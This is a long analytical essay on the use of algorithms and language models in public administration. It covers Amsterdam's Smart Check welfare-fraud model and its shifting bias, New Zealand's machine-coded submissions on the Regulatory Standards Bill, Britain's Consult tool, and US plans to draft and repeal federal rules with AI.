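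Smart Check marked any application that scored above 0.56. An imaginary applicant starts at −0.5. Her earlier benefits add 0.5, her assets add 0.4 and everything else subtracts 0.1. The total is 0.3, which gives a score of 0.57, so the model marks her application. If her assets had added only 0.3, she would have scored 0.55 and her application would not have been marked. An employee can follow this reasoning without training in statistics, but it explains only one application at a time. Gender and nationality were also not among the 15 data points, so no curve could show that the model treated one group worse than another.

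### What the Participation Council could change

The Participation Council, or Participatieraad, advised the city on welfare. Its powers came from Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), an ordinance that gave it up to 15 members and reserved at least a third of the seats for welfare clients. Most of the other seats went to organisations that represented clients. The council could advise on policy at any stage, whether or not officials had asked. The mayor and aldermen, who form the city's executive, had to consider the advice expressly, but the ordinance did not require them to follow it or give a reasoned reply.

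According to Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, the Smart Check team gave the members a detailed presentation at the end of 2021. It covered the algorithm's purpose, its data, the bias analysis and the changes to employees' work, and the team then answered questions. Two more meetings followed. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, told the journalists that members distrusted the system from the start and wanted to know whether it would help or harm them.

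In March 2022 the Participation Council advised the city to stop. It objected that using year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory and that the city was using data on citizens without transparency or democratic control. It also thought the intrusion on applicants was disproportionate, since only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

The team removed age and other variables that might introduce bias, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. The city did not stop the project, and the Participation Council took no further part in it, so the process counts as placation on Arnstein's ladder.

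The council members did not need to master the model to object to it. Explaining how its 15 curves add up does not address the objection that the city should not score welfare applicants at all.

### How the bias moved between groups

The city tested its first model in May 2022, two months after the Participation Council gave its advice. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city ran the model on applications from the previous year, and investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30 percent more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

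There are several ways to measure this kind of unfairness, and they can point in opposite directions. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants marked, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Applicants wrongly marked, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrong marks, as a share of all marks | 39.60% | 33.33% |
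| Applicants wrongly marked, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the third measure and all other applicants on the other three. Officials chose the second measure because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is reasonable, but it has a drawback. The second measure is the first multiplied by the third, so if the second is equal across groups and the model marks one group more often, a larger share of the other group's marks must be wrong, however the model is programmed. The definition of fairness was a political choice that officials built into the model, like the weight on travel time in the earlier example of two bus plans.

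The same figures imply that investigators had judged about 47 percent of the Dutch applications and 60 percent of the non-Dutch ones to be worth investigating. Non-Dutch applicants may have made more errors, or investigators may have judged them more harshly. The model could not be used to distinguish between these two explanations, because it was trained on about 3,400 past investigations and the city admitted that their labels were partly subjective.

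To correct the bias against migrants, the team reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. In the standard version of this technique, a case's weight is the number of cases with the same nationality group and outcome that one would expect if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Suppose 300 cases involve people of non-Western nationality, and half of all cases were worth investigating. One would then expect 150 of the 300 to be worth investigating. If 180 actually were, each of those counts as 150/180, or 0.83 of a case. Each of the other 120 counts as 150/120, or 1.25 cases.

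The reweighted model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. It also seemed about 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But it still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal treatment of migrants overall might hide unfairness to migrant women, or to those in certain postcodes.

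The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The city's register entry dates the pilot from April to July 2023, although Lighthouse Reports places the live phase between June and August. The bias was now reversed, with women 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The city's earlier tests had found that its caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often.

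Smart Check also flagged too many people. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of ordinary applicants. If half of the training cases and 7 percent of real applications deserved investigation, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would mean only about a 9 percent chance that a real application deserved it. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

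Chance may partly explain the 22 percent gap between women and men. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly marked 10 percent of the men. It would then have wrongly marked about 98 women and 80 men, and a fair model would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time. If the model wrongly marked 20 percent of the men, the same relative gap would arise by chance less than 4 percent of the time. This may be why Open Research Amsterdam calls the bias analysis inconclusive while the journalists report that bias had returned.

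The two sides also disagree about accuracy. According to Open Research Amsterdam, Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. The journalists found that it led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The journalists' account is better supported because they used the city's own results and published the figures. But the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results, and there was no side-by-side comparison because the model had replaced the old selection method during the pilot.

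### Who stopped the pilot

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the elected city council that he had decided to stop Smart Check because the city could not be certain that it did not discriminate. He later said that he would have found a biased pilot very hard to justify, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. Earlier that month, De Zwart had recommended ending the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted perhaps another year to improve the model.

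The Participation Council had no power to stop the pilot. It could only try to persuade the executive, and in March 2022 it had failed. Its opposition may have made the project riskier to defend, but Groot Wassink gave the test results and the likely political criticism as the reasons for ending it. If the pilot had met the city's chosen measure of fairness, Smart Check would probably have continued, even though the objections about privacy and proportionality would have been just as strong.

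The city's descriptions give participation more credit than this account does. Open Research Amsterdam's *Citizen participation methods for Artificial Intelligence* presents the Participation Council as an example for other AI projects. It praises the members' "valuable input" and mentions that the city eventually discontinued the algorithm, but omits that they had asked the city to do so. The platform's longer account reports their advice to stop, yet concludes that citizen participation played "a crucial role" in the algorithm's development. That is true of the variables, but the members had advised against using the algorithm, and officials used their advice to improve its design.

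De Koning doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check, because he thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. He may be right, but a consultation that officials expect to end in refusal can only help them refine what they already plan to do, and they ought to tell participants so at the start. The city's conduct looks more like open disagreement than an attempt to legitimize its plan through procedure in the longer account, which reports that the members refused. A reader of the shorter account could easily assume that they had approved.

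The best argument against the Participation Council's advice is that the city's own tests found caseworkers were biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping it meant going back to those caseworkers. Van der Vliet agreed that the old system discriminated and said her group had always maintained this. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. So although the pilot produced rare evidence of caseworkers' bias, ending it removed much of the pressure to address that bias.

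In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council by repealing its ordinance. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) explained that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly. Nothing in the decision links the repeal to Smart Check. A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a successor with six to twelve members. It too can only advise, and former members of the Participation Council cannot join.

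### Councillors who answer for the system

Amsterdam's elected councillors had more formal power than the Participation Council, since they can question and dismiss aldermen, but they heard about Smart Check much later. Officials told them in March 2023, when the pilot was about to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, told the journalists that the city council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. She thought the city's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified and what counts as bias.

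Councillors got a closer look at the model only after the alderman, Groot Wassink, had made his decision. His officials presented the evaluation to a committee in early 2024, and two parties asked for a technical session on how the model worked and how to measure bias, which took place in March. On 17 April the city council agreed with the decision. According to Open Research Amsterdam's timeline, Groot Wassink had made it nearly five months earlier, although Open Research Amsterdam also writes that the decision was in the council's hands.

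In its 2023 report on Amsterdam's algorithms, the city's audit office urged the executive to make decisions about fairness itself and to discuss with councillors how certain the city should be that an algorithm is free of bias. The executive accepted both points in an October letter, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), and promised to hold the discussion in the first half of 2024. Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check before that discussion took place, because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. Since no statistical test can provide certainty, neither the caseworkers nor almost any model could meet that standard.

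Other Dutch cities have had similar difficulties. For *Governance and Communication of Algorithmic Decision Making*, Elisa Jonk and Deniz Iren (2021) interviewed key staff and decision-makers at eight municipalities. Most used algorithms ad hoc, had no settled process for developing them, and often relied on outside firms without systematic oversight. The interviewees wanted guidance, and even supervision, from the national government. The study was small and did not test what councillors understood. Still, councillors learn about algorithms mainly from officials. If officials have no systematic way of assessing an algorithm, councillors will have little information to draw on when voters hold them responsible.

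### Does a human check help?

Amsterdam stated in its register entry that there was "no automated decision-making", because employees checked every marked application. Many laws also rely on human review as a safeguard. European data protection law, for instance, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask. They often defer to a computer's advice, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse. In an experiment, Green and Yiling Chen (2019) asked online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend or miss their court dates. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk scores still predicted less accurately than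 the algorithm alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's well.

Green's second, more serious claim is that requiring human oversight can legitimise a flawed system, because it lets an agency adopt the algorithm while assuring the public that a person remains in charge. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee at the end of the process instead of the officials who chose the system. Amsterdam's entry gives this worry some support, because it mentions work instructions and training to keep staff from trusting the model too much, but no test of whether they caught its mistakes.

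Some evidence suggests that human checks can work. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault caused a screening tool to show some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. They could also use information from the call and case records, which Green and Chen's participants lacked. An agency can support such checks by giving checkers independent information and enough time to use it.

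The welfare office can also test the staff who review the applications its model marks. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A welfare office could do the same with invented applications that the model has wrongly marked. If staff cleared 90 out of 100, their review would be correcting most of the model's mistakes, but if they cleared only 20, the office would know that the review was mostly ineffective. Green would accept much of this, since he wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

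But even a good checker sees one application at a time. In the earlier example, she and her colleagues would have had to notice that 98 of the wrong marks over several months fell on women and 80 on men. Finding such a bias takes statistics on the whole system, which Amsterdam collected, and correcting it takes someone with the authority to act on them. Green proposes that agencies submit their evidence for democratic review and approval before they adopt an algorithm. Under such a rule, Amsterdam's councillors would have held their technical session before the pilot began, and they would have had the Participation Council's advice to stop when they voted.

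## Public submissions read by machine in New Zealand and Britain

New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation received 22,821 written submissions on a single proposal between November 2024 and January 2025. It used a large language model to sort them by whether the writer supported or opposed the proposal, and the model classified 88 percent as opposed. Parliament passed the proposal into law ten months after submissions closed.

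The proposed Regulatory Standards Bill would set out principles for good lawmaking, with a strong emphasis on individual liberty and property rights, and create a board to hear complaints about laws that departed from those principles. Its champion was David Seymour, the Minister for Regulation and leader of ACT, a small libertarian party in the governing coalition. Many opponents objected that the principles left out the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs.

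### How the ministry counted

According to the Ministry for Regulation's *Summary of Submissions* (2025), 16,101 submissions came by email and 6,720 through an online form. The consultancy Public Voice processed all of them with the LLM, following rules the ministry had drawn up.

| Submitter | Oppose | Partly support | Support | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 19,718 | 28 | 28 | 2,566 | 22,340 |
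| Iwi and hapū (Māori tribes and subtribes) | 89 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 114 |
| Organisations | 301 | 11 | 9 | 46 | 367 |
| Total | 20,108 | 39 | 37 | 2,637 | 22,821 |

*Official information request* (2025), a Ministry for Regulation letter dated 17 June 2025, gives the total as 22,281. The table adds up to 22,821, so the letter probably has two digits swapped.

The ministry released the model's prompts, or written instructions, in response to a request under New Zealand's freedom of information law. They are in a letter of 10 July 2025, also titled *Official information request* (2025). The longer of the two prompts had the model classify each submission as support, partial support, oppose or unclear. Submitters counted as supporters only if they endorsed the bill as a whole, as partial supporters if they wanted it to pass only after changes, and as opponents if they wanted it withdrawn.

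The prompt listed seventeen further situations in which the model should choose "oppose". Some were obvious, such as a writer stating "I do not support". Others counted criticism as opposition, for example when a writer rejected a key component of the bill, called its principles unbalanced, or endorsed the submissions of two named academics or a trade union. The list is repetitive and oddly specific, and it looks as if someone added a rule each time the model got a case wrong.

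A shorter prompt covered question 33 on the online form. It counted "yes" as support for the bill and "no" as opposition, unless the rest of the submission contradicted the answer. It also had a fifth class, "neutral", which does not appear in the published table.

The letter labels both prompts as being for the online form, but seven in ten submissions came by email, and the letter doesn't make clear which prompt the consultancy used for those. The ministry also didn't name the model. It referred the requester to a published list of tools, which mentions "fine-tuned language models" without identifying any. An outsider who reads the rules therefore still cannot repeat the count.

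### Two doubtful submissions

Suppose someone writes "Our regulations work well. Nothing needs to change" in the online form and leaves question 33 blank. She has not mentioned the bill and may know nothing about it. A cautious human coder would probably choose "unclear", but under a rule in the short prompt, a writer who thinks regulation is fine and adds nothing else counts as opposed. If she had ticked "yes" at question 33, she would most likely have counted as a partial supporter under another rule.

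Suppose a second person writes: "These principles put property and profit ahead of our rivers and Māori rights. Please write fairer ones. I do like the idea of a board that hears complaints." This submission fits three of the long prompt's classes. The writer sees some good in the bill but has reservations, which is part of the definition of partial support. He also disagrees with aspects of the bill without opposing it entirely, which counts as "unclear" under a note at the end of the prompt. Finally, he criticises the bill for putting property rights and productivity above the environment and Māori rights, which is one of the seventeen situations for "oppose". The prompt has no order of precedence, but its instruction is to choose "oppose" in "any of these situations", so "oppose" is the most likely result.

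The rule is defensible, because most people who sent the ministry only criticism probably did want the bill dropped, and a model that counted only submissions containing the word "oppose" would have missed them. Still, the 88 percent figure depends partly on officials' judgement that criticism meant opposition.

The model's errors could not have changed the overall result. Opposition would have fallen below half only if the model had wrongly classed about 8,700 submissions as "oppose", which is 43 percent of the submissions in that class. Even if all the unclear submissions had come from supporters, opponents would have outnumbered supporters by more than seven to one.

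The figure for support is much more sensitive to coding errors. If just one in 200 of the submissions that the model coded as opposed actually supported the bill, the true number of supporters would be about 176 instead of 76. The figure also changed between the ministry's own drafts. In a briefing of 21 February, *Regulatory Standards Bill* (2025), Ministry for Regulation officials reported 100 supporters and partial supporters among 22,556 submissions. A month later, they counted 76 among 22,821.

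Ministry staff had meanwhile coded a sample by hand and refined the model until its results "closely matched" theirs. In the final briefing of 19 March, also titled *Regulatory Standards Bill* (2025), officials again assured Seymour that the two sets of results aligned. The published account of the method gives neither the sample's size nor an agreement score. Because staff tuned the model on this sample, it will match hand coding more closely there than on other submissions. The usual precaution is to test such a model on a fresh set afterwards.

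### Whose reasons the officials read

Sorting the submissions by position did not show the ministry why people objected, so staff read a sample of 939 by hand and tagged the themes. The sample included submissions from organisations, iwi and hapū, and any other submission longer than 10,000 characters (roughly 1,600 words). Another 605 met these criteria but reused someone else's text, so staff grouped them with the originals.

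The 939 made up 4.1 percent of the submissions but 34.4 percent of the text, so they were on average about twelve times as long as the rest. Officials chose them because long submissions were likely to have more detailed comments on parts of the bill. That is a sensible way to collect arguments quickly, but the sample included 357 of the 367 organisations and only 482 of the 22,340 individuals, or about one in 46. A decisive point made in 300 words was much less likely to reach the ministry's list of themes than an ordinary one made in 2,000.

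The Ministry for Regulation denied that it had ignored anyone. It said its staff had opened every email to check what it was, and had read hundreds of shorter submissions with detailed feedback, including some from academics and lawyers. The ministry was confident that it had captured the full range of views, and it may have, but it published no test of this, such as reading a few hundred of the remaining short submissions at random to look for new arguments.

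People could also have read every submission. If the average submission was 300 words long, one person reading at the usual speed would have needed about 60 eight-hour days, and a team of six could have finished in two weeks. Tagging the themes would have added time. The minister's timetable was a tighter constraint than the amount of text. Seymour wanted Cabinet decisions by April and a bill by May, so on 21 February, when staff had read about 40 percent of the sample, the Ministry for Regulation told him that it would have to advise him within days on how to proceed.

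According to the same briefing, a significant number of people thought a bill was already before Parliament. Many believed that every law would have to comply with the principles, although Parliament would be free to depart from them. Some of the opposition was therefore to a stricter scheme than the one proposed, a misunderstanding that no count of positions could show. The officials passed these objections on anyway, which seems right, because when thousands of people misread a proposal, whoever explained it is partly at fault.

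### The claim about bots

In June 2025 Seymour dismissed the submissions, telling RNZ that 99.5 percent of them existed because "somebody figured out how to make a bot make fake submissions" (*ACT leader David Seymour suggested 'bots' drove 'fake submissions'*, 2025). Asked for evidence, he said "we've looked at them".

His officials had also looked at the submissions, and in February they had told him something different. They had found many "template" submissions, based wholly or largely on a shared text, but these appeared to come from real members of the public. An initial check of email addresses had found no evidence of spam bots. When someone later asked for the evidence behind the 99.5 percent figure, the ministry replied on 2 July, in another *Official information request* (2025), that no such information existed and that it had no definition of a bot.

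Seymour did not explain his number, but it may come from the share of submissions that did not support the bill, which was 99.56 percent in the February briefing.

He later said that he had meant "online campaigns", which produce "non-representative samples" of public opinion. This is a much better argument than the first. People choose whether to answer a consultation, campaigners recruit many of them, and the ministry itself noted that it had not assessed whether they resembled the population. The submissions therefore don't show that 88 percent of New Zealanders opposed the bill. But people who join a campaign are still real people, and there is no sign here of the fake comments that are a problem elsewhere. In the United States, investigators traced millions of comments on a 2017 internet rule to invented or borrowed identities.

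The ministry's July letter reproduces the templates, which include text from an emeritus professor, a Labour Party press release, a Facebook post and a list of 100 sentences on how the bill would breach the Treaty. That list shows why campaign letters are hard to count. There are about 75 million ways to choose five of its sentences, so software that looks for identical letters would find almost none among letters written this way. An LLM can detect that the letters make the same few points, which is probably the strongest practical reason to use one.

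People disagree about what officials should do next. In RNZ's *The David Seymour ‘bots’ debate* (2025), David Wilson, the Clerk of the House of Representatives, recalled that campaigns used to send in photocopied forms. Parliamentary committees treat identical submissions as one and tell members how many arrived, because submissions are meant to inform members, who learn nothing from reading the same page 10,000 times. Jordan Williams of the Taxpayers' Union, a pressure group that has built its own submission tools, called it undemocratic to treat similar submissions as identical. He wanted officials to use AI to find the unique points.

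Duncan Webb, a Labour MP, was happy to skip 500 copies of a stock text but not 500 postcards with three handwritten sentences each. He described reading through a lot of repetition before finding one submission that "actually changes the way you think about the problem". Wilson and Webb both describe looking for reasons, and for that purpose the number of people who give a reason hardly matters. The number matters when a government wants to know how much resistance it will meet.

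### From consultation to law

The bill went ahead, and a select committee, the group of MPs that examines a bill in detail, invited its own submissions. It received about seven times as many as before. Of the 159,000 submissions, the committee counted 156,882 as opposed, 1,191 as in support and 927 as neutral or unclear, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Select committee backs contentious Regulatory Standards Bill despite overwhelming opposition* (2025). The committee recommended that the bill proceed.

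The committee did hear some of the opponents. The Spinoff's *Regulatory Standards Bill hearing, day four* reports that 208 submitters spoke over 30 hours of hearings, an average of just under nine minutes each, though no MP attended in the committee room. The same arithmetic Dahl used shows that hearing everyone at that rate would have taken about 2,900 eight-hour days.

The Ministry for Regulation's briefing of 8 July 2025, *Regulatory Standards Bill*, describes how officials handled the written submissions, which then numbered about 166,000 by their count. Officials and the consultancy Allen + Clarke searched for submissions that commented on specific clauses. They had found about 750 by then, fewer than one in 200, and the ministry had reviewed 684 of them. This filter was better than the one the ministry had used in the earlier consultation, because it selected submissions by content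 instead of length. Allen + Clarke was also reading all the others to summarise their general sentiment and themes.

In their 8 July briefing, officials recommended 15 changes to the bill and wanted the minister's answer the next day. The committee was still holding hearings that week, and the summary of everyone's views was not due until 16 July. Officials therefore drew on the detailed submissions without yet knowing the overall balance of opinion. Knowing it would have made no difference, because they assessed each suggestion against the government's "policy intent", which began with a promise in the coalition agreement to pass the act as soon as practicable. Most of the people who suggested improvements also thought that the bill should not proceed, but the ministry could act only on their suggestions.

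At least one change matched a common complaint from submitters, that the minister would have too much power over the new board. RNZ's *Regulatory Standards Bill back in the House* (2025) reports that when the bill returned to the House in November, Seymour welcomed an amendment giving the Governor-General, the King's representative, the formal role the minister would have had in constituting the board. Governors-General act on ministers' advice, so the amendment reduced the minister's power less than it might seem. The government also accepted some minor rewording of the principles.

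Parliament passed the bill on 13 November 2025, by 68 votes to 55 according to The Spinoff's *Underdog tale*. National, the largest governing party, had promised ACT that it would pass the bill. RNZ's *Where next for Regulatory Standards Bill?* (2025) reported in July that New Zealand First, the third coalition partner, was also committed to it.

Another of Seymour's bills, the Treaty Principles Bill, drew a record of some 300,000 submissions, most of them also hostile. National had promised to support it only as far as a committee, and Parliament voted it down in April 2025. Public anger may have made it easier for National to oppose the bill. But the two bills met similarly heavy opposition within a few months of each other, and the plainest difference between them was what the coalition parties had already agreed to in writing.

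The machine's count could therefore be accurate and still have no effect on the decision. A better model would have reclassified a few hundred submissions, and the bill would still have passed by 13 votes. In New Zealand, the government had settled the main question before it asked the public. That mattered more than whether the software classified submissions correctly, which is what critics of machine coding tend to ask about. On Arnstein's ladder this is consultation. It was not quite procedural legitimation, because ministers could hardly cite a response that was 88 percent hostile as a sign of consent, and Seymour tried to discredit it instead.

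A defender of the government would reply that representative democracy ought to work this way. The coalition parties had won an election and had a majority, and the 159,000 people who chose to write in are not the electorate. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats submissions as a referendum, but a weaker one to someone who expected the government to explain, before it invited comments, that it had already agreed to pass a bill of some kind.

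The law has been in force since 1 July 2026. A minister who introduces a bill must now publish a statement on whether it is consistent with the principles and explain any inconsistency (New Zealand Government, *Statutory guidance issued to help protect Kiwis’ rights*, 2026). The government has also replaced its regulatory impact statements, which Seymour said could run to more than 100 pages, with summaries of fewer than 20. The new board is taking complaints (*Regulatory Standards Act takes effect, Board ready for work*, 2026) and publishes its assessments. Courts cannot enforce the principles (RNZ, *Controversial Regulatory Standards Bill passes third reading*, 2025).

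The act may not last. Labour (2025) promised to repeal it within 100 days of taking office. A week after his whole caucus voted for the act, Winston Peters, the leader of New Zealand First, also vowed to repeal it. The election of 7 November 2026 left nobody with a majority. According to Associated Press' *Deadlocked Final Result In New Zealand's Election* (2026), the final results gave the three coalition parties 65 of 130 seats, Labour and its allies 58, and Opportunity, a new centrist party, seven. If New Zealand First's 12 members joined Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori, there would be 70 votes for repeal, four more than the 66 needed. But Peters was more likely to end up in government with ACT again. On 27 November the old coalition was still in office as a caretaker government, which cannot make significant decisions on its own except in an emergency, according to *Parties to negotiate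 after no one wins majority in New Zealand election* (2026).

### Testing Consult in Britain

New Zealand's ministry published no score, so its experience doesn't show how well machines read submissions. The British government has disclosed more about Consult, a tool that its Incubator for Artificial Intelligence built for civil servants as part of a set of programs called Humphrey.

Consult's task is harder than that of New Zealand's model because Consult sorts answers by theme. An LLM reads the answers to a question in batches and proposes themes, then merges those that overlap. Officials edit the list of themes, and the LLM then assigns each answer the themes that fit, which may be several or none.

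The Scottish Government was the first to use the tool on a live consultation, which concerned the regulation of non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers and received more than 2,000 responses. In May 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that the tool's results were nearly identical to those of human officials, and that the differences had hardly affected the ranking of the themes.

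The incubator measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines two questions. Precision is the share of the tool's labels that the human coders agree with. Recall is the share of the human coders' labels that the tool also found. With *P* for precision and *R* for recall,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An F1 score of 1 means perfect agreement. Consult scored roughly 0.75, which can be compatible with the description "nearly identical". Suppose that human coders find 200 responses that mention practitioner training. The tool also finds 200, but only 150 are the same ones. Precision and recall are both 150/200, so F1 is 0.75. The tool has assigned the theme to 50 responses that don't mention it and missed 50 that do, but its total is exactly right.

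Errors that cancel out matter little to an official who wants to know which concerns are most common. They matter more to the 50 people whom the tool missed, and most for rare themes. If only four people mention a particular drug interaction and the tool misses two, the theme may drop off the list.

Human coders also often disagree with each other, particularly about vague answers, so a tool that agrees with one coder three-quarters of the time may be doing about as well as a second coder would. Researchers can test this by having two people code the same answers separately and comparing their agreement rate with the tool's. It also helps if the coders cannot see the tool's labels. Reviewers who only have to accept or correct a suggestion tend to accept it, for the reasons Ben Green gives about human oversight, and this makes the agreement look better than it is.

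New Zealand's lopsided result raises a different difficulty. When 88 percent of submissions are opposed, a program that labels every one of them "oppose" is right 88 percent of the time, and it finds no supporters at all. Statisticians allow for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement to be expected by chance. Take just two classes, "oppose" and "everything else", and suppose that the model and the staff both put 88 percent of submissions in the first. They would agree about 79 percent of the time even if they labelled at random. If they actually agreed on 92 percent, kappa would be only about 0.62. So when a ministry reports that its model "closely matched" human coders, it needs to publish the score for each class.

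The department estimated that Consult could save officials 75,000 days of analysis a year, worth £20 million in staff costs. The government runs roughly 500 consultations a year, so the saving would be about 150 days for each. This projection depends on how much checking officials still do.

In a later trial, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing the water industry in England and Wales. The government says this took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is about a second and a half per response, so they must have checked the themes and a sample of responses. This is a good way to estimate an error rate, but it will not find the one letter Webb was talking about.

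### What summaries leave out

Ministers seldom see the labels. They read a summary, and when an LLM writes it, minority opinions tend to get too little space. DeliberationBank, a dataset released in 2025, contains the opinions of 3,000 people on ten policy questions, along with judgements from 4,500 people on how well machine-written summaries represented them. Its creators trained a scoring model on these judgements, used it to assess 18 LLMs, and found that the models persistently underrepresented minority positions. They also warned that the order in which a model receives the opinions can affect its summary, though it should not.

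Summaries can also oversimplify what people say. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 LLM summaries of scientific texts with the originals and found that the models often dropped qualifications and stated results too broadly. LLM summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to do this. The study did not test summaries of public submissions, and newer models may do better. But a submission that says "I would accept this if the board were independent" contains the kind of qualification that the models often dropped.

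People have the same failing. In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2024), Yusen Zhang and colleagues tested summaries of texts by groups with differing views, and the human-written summaries were also unfair. The right comparison for an LLM is therefore a tired official on a deadline, not an imaginary one who reads everything and forgets nothing.

Part of the problem is arithmetic, which better models will not change. If a ten-sentence summary allots space in proportion to support, an opinion that 2 percent of people hold gets a fifth of a sentence, so the summary will leave it out. Whoever commissions the summary has to decide whether it should reflect how many people hold each opinion or list every distinct reason once, however few people gave it.

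In New Zealand, the LLM did the counting and staff wrote up the reasons by hand, under headings for and against. Supporters and partial supporters sent 0.33 percent of the submissions, but their reasons fill about three pages of the Ministry for Regulation's summary, against about seven for the opponents'. That division of space would greatly overstate support if read as a measure of opinion, but it is a reasonable way to set out the arguments. A model simply asked to summarise the 22,821 submissions might well have given the supporters a single line.

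Courts in England and Wales assess public consultations against the Gunning principles, named after a 1985 case. They expect a public body to consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give people enough information and time to respond, and conscientiously take their responses into account before it decides. A court can quash a decision that fails this test, although it will not normally apply the principles to an act of Parliament. The principles don't require ministers to read the responses themselves, and ministers have always relied on officials' summaries. Officials who rely on a tool such as Consult would be wise to record what it missed when they checked. A public body that had already signed an agreement to go ahead would have trouble showing that its proposals were still at a formative stage, however carefully it read the responses.

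## Federal rules and bills in the United States, drafted and read with AI

Unlike New Zealand's ministry, American agencies must respond to commenters. If an agency ignores an important point, a judge can strike down its rule. Since 2025 federal officials have tried using LLMs to draft rules and read the comments on them, while some campaigners have used AI platforms to write comments.

### From proposal to rule

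Congress often legislates in general terms and leaves an agency to settle the details, such as how much fine soot the air may contain. The agency does this by issuing a rule, which has the force of law. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it normally has to follow a procedure known as notice and comment:

1. Staff draft a proposed rule and a preamble, which explains the agency's evidence and reasoning. If the rule is important, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the draft, and reviews it again before the rule becomes final.
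2. The agency publishes the proposal and invites comments from anyone, usually for 30 to 60 days.
3. Staff consider the comments and answer the significant ones, roughly those that would require a change in the rule if they were right. The agency then publishes the final rule with its reasons.
4. People whom the rule harms can sue. A judge will set it aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for instance because the agency overlooked an important aspect of the problem or contradicted its own evidence.
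5. Congress can cancel the rule with a resolution, which normally needs the president's signature. Before 2025 it had done so only 20 times.

To repeal a rule, an agency generally has to write a new one, which typically takes a year (Government Executive, 2025).

White House reviewers, agency staff and judges all have to read something in this procedure, but members of Congress don't, because a rule stands if they do nothing. Step 3 requires the most reading. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of a recent change to one number, the limit on fine particles in the air, which took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. One official spending a minute on each comment would have needed about 1,460 eight-hour days.

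The act requires "consideration" of the comments but does not specify who must consider them, and agency heads have always relied on staff summaries. A federal appeals court once warned that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" might breach the duty. Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that an official who merely approves an LLM's analysis could breach it too. Both work for Governing for Impact, a progressive policy group, and they admit that the limits of the court's warning are far from clear.

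### A tool for deleting regulations

In July 2025 the Washington Post obtained a plan to use AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. The plan came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led. According to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which relays the Post's report, an AI tool would examine about 200,000 regulations and find about 100,000 to delete. The deadline was January 2026, the first anniversary of President Trump's return to office.

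DOGE pitched what seems to be a version of the same tool, SweetREX, to the Department of Housing and Urban Development. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes documents about the pitch that a legal group obtained. The tool would recommend that the department keep, delete or partly delete each rule. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and staff would make the final decision. Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes AI in rulemaking, reports that the tool could also draft the proposal, analyse the comments and draft the final rule, which is nearly all the work in the first three steps.

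Staff kept the final say, but under the instructions, elimination was "the default case" and anyone who disagreed was to enter a reason in a spreadsheet. This reversed the normal requirement that an agency justify repealing a rule.

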